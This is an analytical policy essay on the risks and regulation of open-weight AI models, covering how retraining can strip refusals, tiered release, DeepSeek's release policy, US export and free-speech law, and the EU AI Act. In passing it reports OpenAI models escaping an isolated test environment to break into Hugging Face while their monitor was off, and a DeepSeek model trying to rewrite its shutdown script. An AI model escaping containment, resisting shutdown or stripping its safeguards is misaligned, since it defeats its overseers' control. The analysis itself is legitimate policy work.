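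The count also leaves out what people do with the models. Some may want violent fiction or frank medical answers, and others may be researchers. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removal merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the results to everyone. Neither gave figures for misuse. Estimating the harm from these copies would require knowing which crimes involved one and whether the offender could have managed without it.

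### Who is stopped, and for how long

Refusal training stops a novice who downloads the original model, cannot get round its refusals by prompting and does not look for a modified copy. Many people may fit that description, especially those acting on impulse. Refusal training does not stop a technically able individual, and criminal groups and states would have no more trouble getting past it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that current methods of tamper-resistant training can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples.

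Filtering can stop more people. If someone removes the refusals from a filtered model, others who download it still get a model that lacks the knowledge. A technically able individual with no training in biology may be unable to find the right documents to supply the missing knowledge, or to judge their quality. A state with its own biologists could do both, and a criminal group that recruits a biologist might too. The evidence for hacking is much less encouraging, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill despite the cuts to its training data.

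It is not clear how long filtering would hold off a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues chose to run their attack for 17 hours, but an attacker with better methods might need less time. As with Anderson's tiger teams, a failed attack does not show that a better one would fail.

No safeguard in these studies meets the definition of a security boundary. Anyone who downloads a model can alter its refusals, and filtering does not separate trusted from untrusted users, because it leaves everyone with the same gaps.

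Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them hard enough. It is often unclear how hard this is for a particular model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do once the safeguards are gone.

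## The argument from removable safeguards to restricted release

If determined adversaries can eventually defeat the safeguards inside an open-weight model, it may seem to follow that developers should not publish the weights of capable models. That conclusion needs more steps than people usually spell out:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, adversaries will have them.
2. The adversaries, or someone who supplies them, can remove the safeguards.
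3. Anyone judging the risk of publication must therefore treat the model as if it had no safeguards.
4. Without safeguards, the model adds serious harm to what people can already do with other models and tools.
5. That harm outweighs the benefits of publication.
6. A restriction would prevent the harm.

If all six premises are true, there is a strong case for a restriction, which could be a ban, a delay or a limit on who may download the files. But the removability of safeguards supports only premises 1 to 3. If someone removes the refusals from a published model that can barely hold a conversation, the first three premises are true of that model, but nobody has a reason to restrict it. A model can also be dangerous with its safeguards in place, as Kimi K3 was when it attempted offensive hacking in government tests. The risk in that case came from the model's ability.

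Removability does rule out one reassurance. A developer cannot answer a worried government by promising that the published model will refuse harmful requests.

### Common ground about published weights

Both sides largely accept the first three premises. The industry letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign, wrote three days after the letter appeared that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights.

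Most people lack the machines to run the largest models, which might be an objection to premise 1, but they can rent machines or use a copy that someone else runs. Developers could try to screen the people who download a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, consider such limits difficult to enforce, and cite Meta's experience with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Licence terms are also difficult to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military projects, which the licence forbade.

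Premise 2 is less secure when the safeguard is the model's lack of certain knowledge, because an adversary has to supply that knowledge. In a careful version of premise 3, refusals and classifiers therefore do not count as safeguards, but a model's lack of knowledge does to some extent. Amodei also sees promise in new training methods for open-weight models, including joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

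Premise 3 has a bigger problem, since refusals still stop people who never look for a modified copy. An assessment that treats the model as having no safeguards includes harm that refusals would prevent, so it gives an upper limit on harm rather than a forecast.

The limit is probably close to the truth for biological attacks, where determined people account for most of the danger, and further from it for harassment with faked sexual images. Even there, the safeguards may stop fewer people than one would hope. Kapoor and colleagues observe that once someone has adapted an image generator for this purpose and shared it, nonexperts can use it much more easily than Photoshop. A casual offender might find the adapted version first and never encounter the safeguards.

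A cautious government can reasonably start from the upper limit, but it should not treat that figure as its best estimate when it weighs harm against benefits.

### What a release adds

Premise 4 concerns marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from hosted models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but it may add little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

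Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open-weight models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found that six had left out or only partly covered some steps. They concluded that those studies could not establish an increase in risk by themselves, though they did not claim the studies were wrong.

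They also worked through two kinds of misuse.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without open-weight models | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders search for flaws first, use several layers of protection and pay for reports | Platforms can take images down, but it is hard to stop people making them |
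| What open-weight models add | No evidence of successful malicious use by early 2024 | Easy production of images of specific people, with documented victims |
| Possible new defences | AI can help defenders too | Limiting the general models is not feasible, but action against specially adapted ones is |
| Assessment in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of software flaws is now out of date. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but in 2026 government testers watched an open-weight model complete a simulated attack on a company network. Faked images are still a good example of why removability matters, because the provider of a hosted image generator can enforce limits that users of an open-weight one can easily get round.

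A common objection to premise 4 is that comparable models are already available. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way by showing that other models could do what Amazon's bypass had unlocked. A developer of open-weight models can use the same defence whenever a rival has published an equally capable model.

The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose that criminals without AI would carry out 100 successful attacks a year, that existing models raise this to 130, and that a new release would raise it to 137. The release would add 7 attacks to the current total, while all AI models together would account for 37 more than if there were no AI.

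Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of attacks by 5%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but together they raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Two developers with equally capable models could each correctly claim that their own release has a marginal risk of zero, because each expects the other to publish, but the harm would still happen.

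The right comparison therefore depends on who is deciding. A single developer can prevent only the 7 additional attacks, since withholding one model leaves the others in circulation. A government that sets a rule for many developers should compare what happens if all of them follow it with what happens if none do. That difference may be much larger than the marginal risk of any one model, but only if the rule applies to most of the developers who matter.

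Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it has no method for weighing added risk against added benefits or against the downsides of withholding a model.

### What defenders gain

Premise 5 requires that comparison. The signatories of the July letter argue that open-weight models let companies and universities build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices for every task, that they strengthen competition, and that they give customers control over their data. Amodei agrees with much of this and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

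Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They rely partly on research about ordinary open-source software, including a 2024 study's estimate that such software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Open-weight models may contribute more or less, so the benefits are about as uncertain as the harm.

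Some of the benefits reduce the harm directly. The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They soon had an example when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company tried using a hosted model from a leading American laboratory in its response. According to Fortune (2026), the model's guardrails against hacking hindered the response team, which switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. The Next Web identifies that model as GLM-5.2 and reports that it reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

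The example shows that strict safeguards can obstruct a victim in an emergency, but it does not show that publishing model weights was the only remedy. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. Such programmes could meet much of the need if defenders join before an attack. However, many potential victims will not expect to need one, and a provider can reject those who apply, whereas defenders can use open weights without anyone's permission.

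The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. Open release can at most make the two sides equal, and attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their repairs. Thezvi adds that attackers used to be short of talent, because most skilled people do not want to be criminals, and that AI makes this shortage matter less.

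A simple calculation shows when a head start helps. Suppose that defenders need D months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and that they get the model T months before attackers do. The attackers then have

D − T

months in which to use the unrepaired flaws, or none if T is at least as large as D. Immediate publication makes T zero. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months. Defenders who use the best hosted models therefore already have a head start on the flaws that a typical open-weight release will expose. If they can make their repairs in three months, publication does them little damage. Organisations without access to those models, or with slow repairs, have no such protection.

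In biology, unlike hacking, a head start of a few months may make almost no difference. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. This is a reason to judge biological ability more strictly than hacking ability, but Amodei presents it as a concern for testing to resolve and gives no evidence that any published model has this ability. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the studies provide little reassurance now.

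### Whether a restriction would work

A government can restrict only the developers and users it can reach. The Next Web reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline in June, and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%. An American rule against publishing weights would not have applied to that release, and because many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, the best model available for download might be the same with or without the rule.

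A ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but an attacker could ignore it. Amodei points out that people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Even if a release would do more harm than good, a restriction may not be worthwhile. Let H be the harm that the release would add and B its benefits. If the restriction prevents a share r of the harm and sacrifices a share l of the benefits, it is worthwhile only when

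rH > lB,

leaving aside the cost of enforcement. Suppose the harm is worth $100 million and the benefits $60 million, so that premise 5 is true. Because many criminals switch to a foreign model, the restriction prevents only 30% of the harm. Because law-abiding companies are reluctant to do the same, it sacrifices 60% of the benefits. It then prevents $30 million of harm at a cost of $36 million. The figures are illustrative, but there is a general reason to expect l to exceed r: honest users are more likely to obey.

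Premise 6 is most plausible for a model that would be clearly stronger than anything already available for download. If the government can regulate its developer, a restriction can keep that level of ability from the public until another developer catches up. A six-month delay could be valuable if defenders use the time. Restricting a model that merely matches existing ones would achieve almost nothing.

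A government can also target models adapted for a harmful use rather than the general model. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible and justified to act against the distribution of models adapted for faking sexual images, even though they saw no practical way to contain the image generators themselves. This would not stop people who already have copies, but it would make the adapted models harder for casual offenders to find, with little effect on honest users.

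### Hosted models can fail too

Another objection to the argument as a whole is that it seems unfair to restrict only open-weight models if hosted ones have the same weaknesses. The signatories of the July letter point out that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* quotes a similar view from the chip maker Nvidia, that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

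The breach of Hugging Face supports this parity argument, because the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had reduced some of the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. During the test, they got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Nobody had jailbroken or stolen them. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no restriction on publishing weights would have prevented the breach.

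Supporters of hosted models usually reply that a provider can monitor its models and withdraw them. The breach supports the claim about withdrawal better than the claim about monitoring. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led to an investigation. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It says that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

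OpenAI successfully withdrew the prototype by deactivating and encrypting it and barring its researchers from using it. It also had records from which it could reconstruct what the models had done. OpenAI could not have done the same with copies that others had downloaded.

The breach thus shows that keeping a model's weights private does not make it safe. The parity argument depends on the stronger claim that open-weight and closed models are about equally risky. That does not follow from the fact that both can fail, because risk also depends on how often they fail, how much damage each failure does and how long it lasts.

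Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can remove its safeguards, and if the thief publishes the weights, everyone can. At worst, the hosted model becomes as exposed as an open-weight model is from the day of its release. The possibility of theft therefore makes hosting less valuable, but it cannot make hosting worse than publication in this respect. Jailbreaks also affect both kinds of model, but only the provider of a hosted model can make everyone use the repaired version. Any developer can have an accident during testing, before it decides whether to publish.

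The signatories' point about concentration is stronger. When many organisations depend on a few hosted models, one failure can affect all those organisations, and outsiders cannot examine the models directly. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors that exposed a huge number of computers at once. They think open-weight models may reduce the problem because users adapt them in different ways. This advantage is smaller if most users run the same popular model unchanged.

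The parity argument is therefore a good reason to examine hosted models as closely as open-weight ones, but it gives no reason to publish a model that would be dangerous in either form.

### Anthropic's alternative and its critics

Anthropic's position comes close to this. In the post of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military dominance or repression. That worry applies whether or not the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His other worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not behave as their developers intend.

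Amodei supports three measures. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It should act against large-scale distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers lets Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release. Amodei thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

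In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models while asking for measures that would have much the same effect. Masnick reasons that if testing catches dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a campaign against distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. Masnick also warns that mandatory testing can turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

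The criticism of the distillation measure is right about misuse but does not address Amodei's greater worry, which is that a government could use a capable model for its own purposes. A safety test would not prevent that, but slowing down that country's developers might. Masnick's stronger point is that the measure would also benefit Anthropic's business. Axios points out that Nvidia, which launched an alliance in support of open models, has a commercial interest too, since it sells more chips when there are more models to run.

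Amodei's proposal partly addresses the concern about the cost of testing, because it would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. But a small company that built a highly capable model would still have to bear the cost.

Testing open and closed models to the same standard could also have unequal results. Suppose the standard forbids giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A hosted model could pass with its classifiers running, but if the testers accept premise 3, an equally capable open-weight model would have to pass without them. The rule would then stop more open-weight models than hosted ones, even though it doesn't mention weights. This reflects a real difference in what each developer can control, but anyone who calls such a rule neutral should acknowledge the effect.

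Amodei and Masnick also disagree about whether openness helps defence. Masnick argues that publishing software code has historically helped people repair flaws faster, and finds little evidence that AI is different. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more than defenders. Neither presents measurements. The comparison with software is weaker for refusals than for ordinary bugs, because people who want weak refusals will not install the repair.

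### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choosing between open and closed. Most models could remain freely available. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with sensitive data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

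Tiered access would preserve some benefits that a ban would eliminate, but how well it protects the weights depends on the tier. A sandbox keeps them behind a security boundary, while weights downloaded by approved users could leak.

The proposal also shifts the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence, before a model is published, that its developer can control the risks. The signatories of the July letter want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and ask governments to avoid premature restrictions. Because publication is irreversible, waiting has some merit when the possible harm is very large. Waiting also has drawbacks, and it loses its advantage if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

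Özcan and colleagues assign much of the work of setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, and they found no common standard in 2025. For example, they note that Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek had published an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows how little one company's caution achieves if others apply different standards, but general benchmarks do not measure that particular risk, so DeepSeek's model was not necessarily more dangerous.

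DeepSeek published its own 12-page tiered policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, describes it in detail. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. It assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns it a tier in each area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
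|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models overall | Analysis against fixed "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models overall | The red-line analysis must also show a documented safety margin |

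At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages and prioritize protections that still work after publication. Its assessments record both how much a model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the cumulative total, which addresses the problem of small steps.

The tiers themselves handle that problem less well, because the boundary between L1 and L2 moves. If a rival publishes a stronger model, one of DeepSeek's models could drop from L2 to L1 without changing. If a rival published a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could then release any weaker model under the ordinary procedure. Red lines would guard against this better if they applied to every tier.

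DeepSeek's tests put premise 3 only partly into practice. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards, because downloaders can run them that way. This could matter a good deal, since ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. But removing service-level safeguards leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To find out what a modified copy could do, DeepSeek would also have to test a version without those refusals.

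DeepSeek's policy relies heavily on the company's own judgement. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article from the business news service Yicai, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, law and product development. It can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins.

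The policy is nevertheless evidence against assuming that foreign developers will publish everything they build. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, says that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. But DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December. Guancha relied on copies others had saved and gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

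## What the law allows

A company can quickly drop its own release policy, so governments may want rules that bind developers for longer. "Restricting weights" can mean four things. A government can block releases by requiring developers to get permission before they post weights. It can bar further distribution of weights that are already public, for instance by ordering websites to take them down. It can bar certain buyers, such as its own contractors, from using a model. Or it can control access to a hosted model, as the US government did with Fable 5.

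| Act | Position in US law | What it can achieve once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release beforehand | No general licensing law, and the free-speech objections are strongest here | Nothing for that model, though it may keep the next one private |
| Barring further distribution | Export rules leave published weights alone | Makes copies harder to find, but leaves existing ones in place |
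| Barring use by certain buyers | Well established for government purchases, harder in the private market | Keeps the model out of those buyers' systems, but does not stop attackers |
| Controlling access to a hosted model | Tried in June 2026 on a disputed legal basis | Little, if people can download the same model or an equally capable one |

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

Export controls come closer than any other part of American law to regulating model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

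BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the controls cover, generally excludes published information and software. *§ 734.7 Published*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, defines unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Weights on Hugging Face fit this definition if their licence lets people pass them on.

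The exclusion for published information does not cover weights that a developer shares only with approved researchers. If those weights were on the control list, the developer would need a licence to send them to a careful laboratory abroad, but not to post them for everyone. This is a strange result for security, but it makes more sense as a rule about information, since requiring a licence cannot keep information secret once everybody has it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exclusion reflects the constitutional value of free access to information.

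The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. Files for making firearms also stay under control when posted online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. BIS could in principle write another exception for weights, which would let it block some American releases beforehand. According to Just Security, such controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Enforcement would also be difficult. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

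### The weights rule of January 2025

BIS added some model weights to the control list in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule created category 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the category excluded weights freely available to the public.

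BIS also did not control closed models trained with fewer calculations than the most advanced published model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. This makes some sense, because guarding a model achieves little when people can download a better one. But the amount of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a single large release anywhere in the world could loosen the controls on everyone else.

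The 2025 rule even covered closed weights that foreign developers had produced with certain advanced chips under American control, but a foreign developer could take its model out of the controls by publishing it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate.

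BIS gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Lawyers often describe the rule as rescinded, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says more cautiously that BIS does not enforce 4E091. This seems right, since the provision on foreign-made weights was still in BIS's regulations on 17 August 2026.

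### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without first consulting the public.

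According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in a specific group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals and did not specify the military-intelligence uses at issue. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

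Both grounds require an export. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's server, and the user gets only text. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export law, but a control on Anthropic's weights would have affected its foreign employees rather than its customers. Such a control might have shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

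The government's supporters can argue that export controls have long applied to software and intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that they exist for products with both civilian and military uses. Loveless presents this side of the case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The government could add that foreign competitors can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology itself.

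Harvard Law Review finds the distillation argument weak. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the original source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chatbot's answers a deemed export when it does not make object code one.

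Another theory treats the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this theory arguably works for particular dangerous answers. But the letter required a licence for the whole model, most of whose answers have nothing to do with weapons. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

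The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which left the dispute about access unsettled. Officials can also control access informally. The law firm Steptoe reports that, around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, while the government worked out a formal review process.

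None of this helps much with open weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, they would have met the definition of published technology, and the government would have had a weaker case for controlling them than it had for the hosted service. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exclusion for published technology anyway, because the model was so widely available. This argument seems weak, since customers could use Fable 5 but never had a copy to pass on.

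### Encryption and free speech

If BIS wrote an exception for weights, developers would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so publishing the code was speech. Requiring official permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, which American courts view with deep suspicion. A licensing system needs clear standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge, and the panel found that the encryption rules did not meet these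 requirements.

The appeals court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite the opinion as settled law. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before a rehearing took place. The original panel had also limited its reasoning to source code and expressed no view on object code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing the code, but not the same programs in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes computers do things, the court allowed more regulation of it than of a pamphlet. The government still had to show that the harm was real rather than conjectural and that its rule would reduce that harm. The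 court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard. BIS's regulations still treat printed and electronic encryption code differently.

Weights are more like object code than source code, because nobody writes them line by line or can read an argument in them. But researchers learn from published weights by studying a model's internal calculations, and developers' training choices shape its output. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

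Even if weights are speech, a government could probably regulate some of what they do. In the DVD case, an appeals court accepted in 2001 that computer programs can be speech but upheld the ban on posting the unscrambling program because the ban targeted the program's function. A law against weights that substantially help people build biological weapons might survive a court challenge for similar reasons. A sudden letter with no published standards, like the one Anthropic received, would be much more vulnerable if it blocked a publication.

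Under the *Junger* standard, proof that safeguards can be removed would also not be enough by itself to justify a rule against publishing weights. The government would need evidence that modified copies cause real harm and that the rule would reduce it.

### What two House chairs recommended

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered where these models come from, how they are trained, how companies acquire them, and whether the United States offers an affordable alternative. Investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

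The chairs cite the removability of safeguards as one reason to act. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that people could strip the safeguards from the newest model made by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, for a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

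The remedies mostly concern where a model comes from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They also want systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product, and government support for American open-weight models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, says this support would include access to federal computing resources.

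A ban on contractors using Chinese models could protect agencies from hidden faults in a model or from dependence on a Chinese supplier. It would not have stopped the attack on the Korean banks, because it would apply only to federal contractors. And if an American developer published an equally capable model, criminals could remove its safeguards too. The recommendations address the risks of relying on Chinese models far better than the risk of modified copies.

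Enforcement would be difficult even when buyers are honest. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove and replace. A company can find a radio on a tower, but it may not recognize a model that a supplier has adapted, renamed and built into another product. The bill of materials is meant to identify such models, but it depends on suppliers telling the truth.

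None of these recommendations is law. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what people may supply to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not added other developers to the list over alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. But the main sanctions statute bars the president from blocking trade in informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit when they stopped the first Trump administration from shutting down TikTok. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without new restrictions.

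### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, including those that foreign developers place on the European market. It does not require a licence to publish weights, but developers must document their models, provide information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation or the information for other companies. This exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, so the clause in Kimi K3's licence about businesses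 with large revenues would probably disqualify the model.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces in its training data. With 100 billion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the limit.

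Developers of these models must test them against adversaries, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It calls for safeguards that are robust enough against adversaries given how the developer releases the model, and it mentions both jailbreaks and retraining attacks. It includes the option of not offering the weights for download at first.

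Under the code, developers should still watch for new risks after release, for example by collecting user reports and monitoring public forums, but they do not have to control copies of the model. They must protect weights from theft only until they publish them, and not at all if the model is less capable than one that people can already download.

The code does not specify how many steps of retraining a safeguard must survive. Refusals have held up poorly in tests, so a strict reader could conclude that nobody should publish a model whose safety depends on them. A developer could still publish a model that is not dangerous even with its refusals removed.

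The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the market or recalled. A recall is less effective than the term suggests once people have downloaded the weights.

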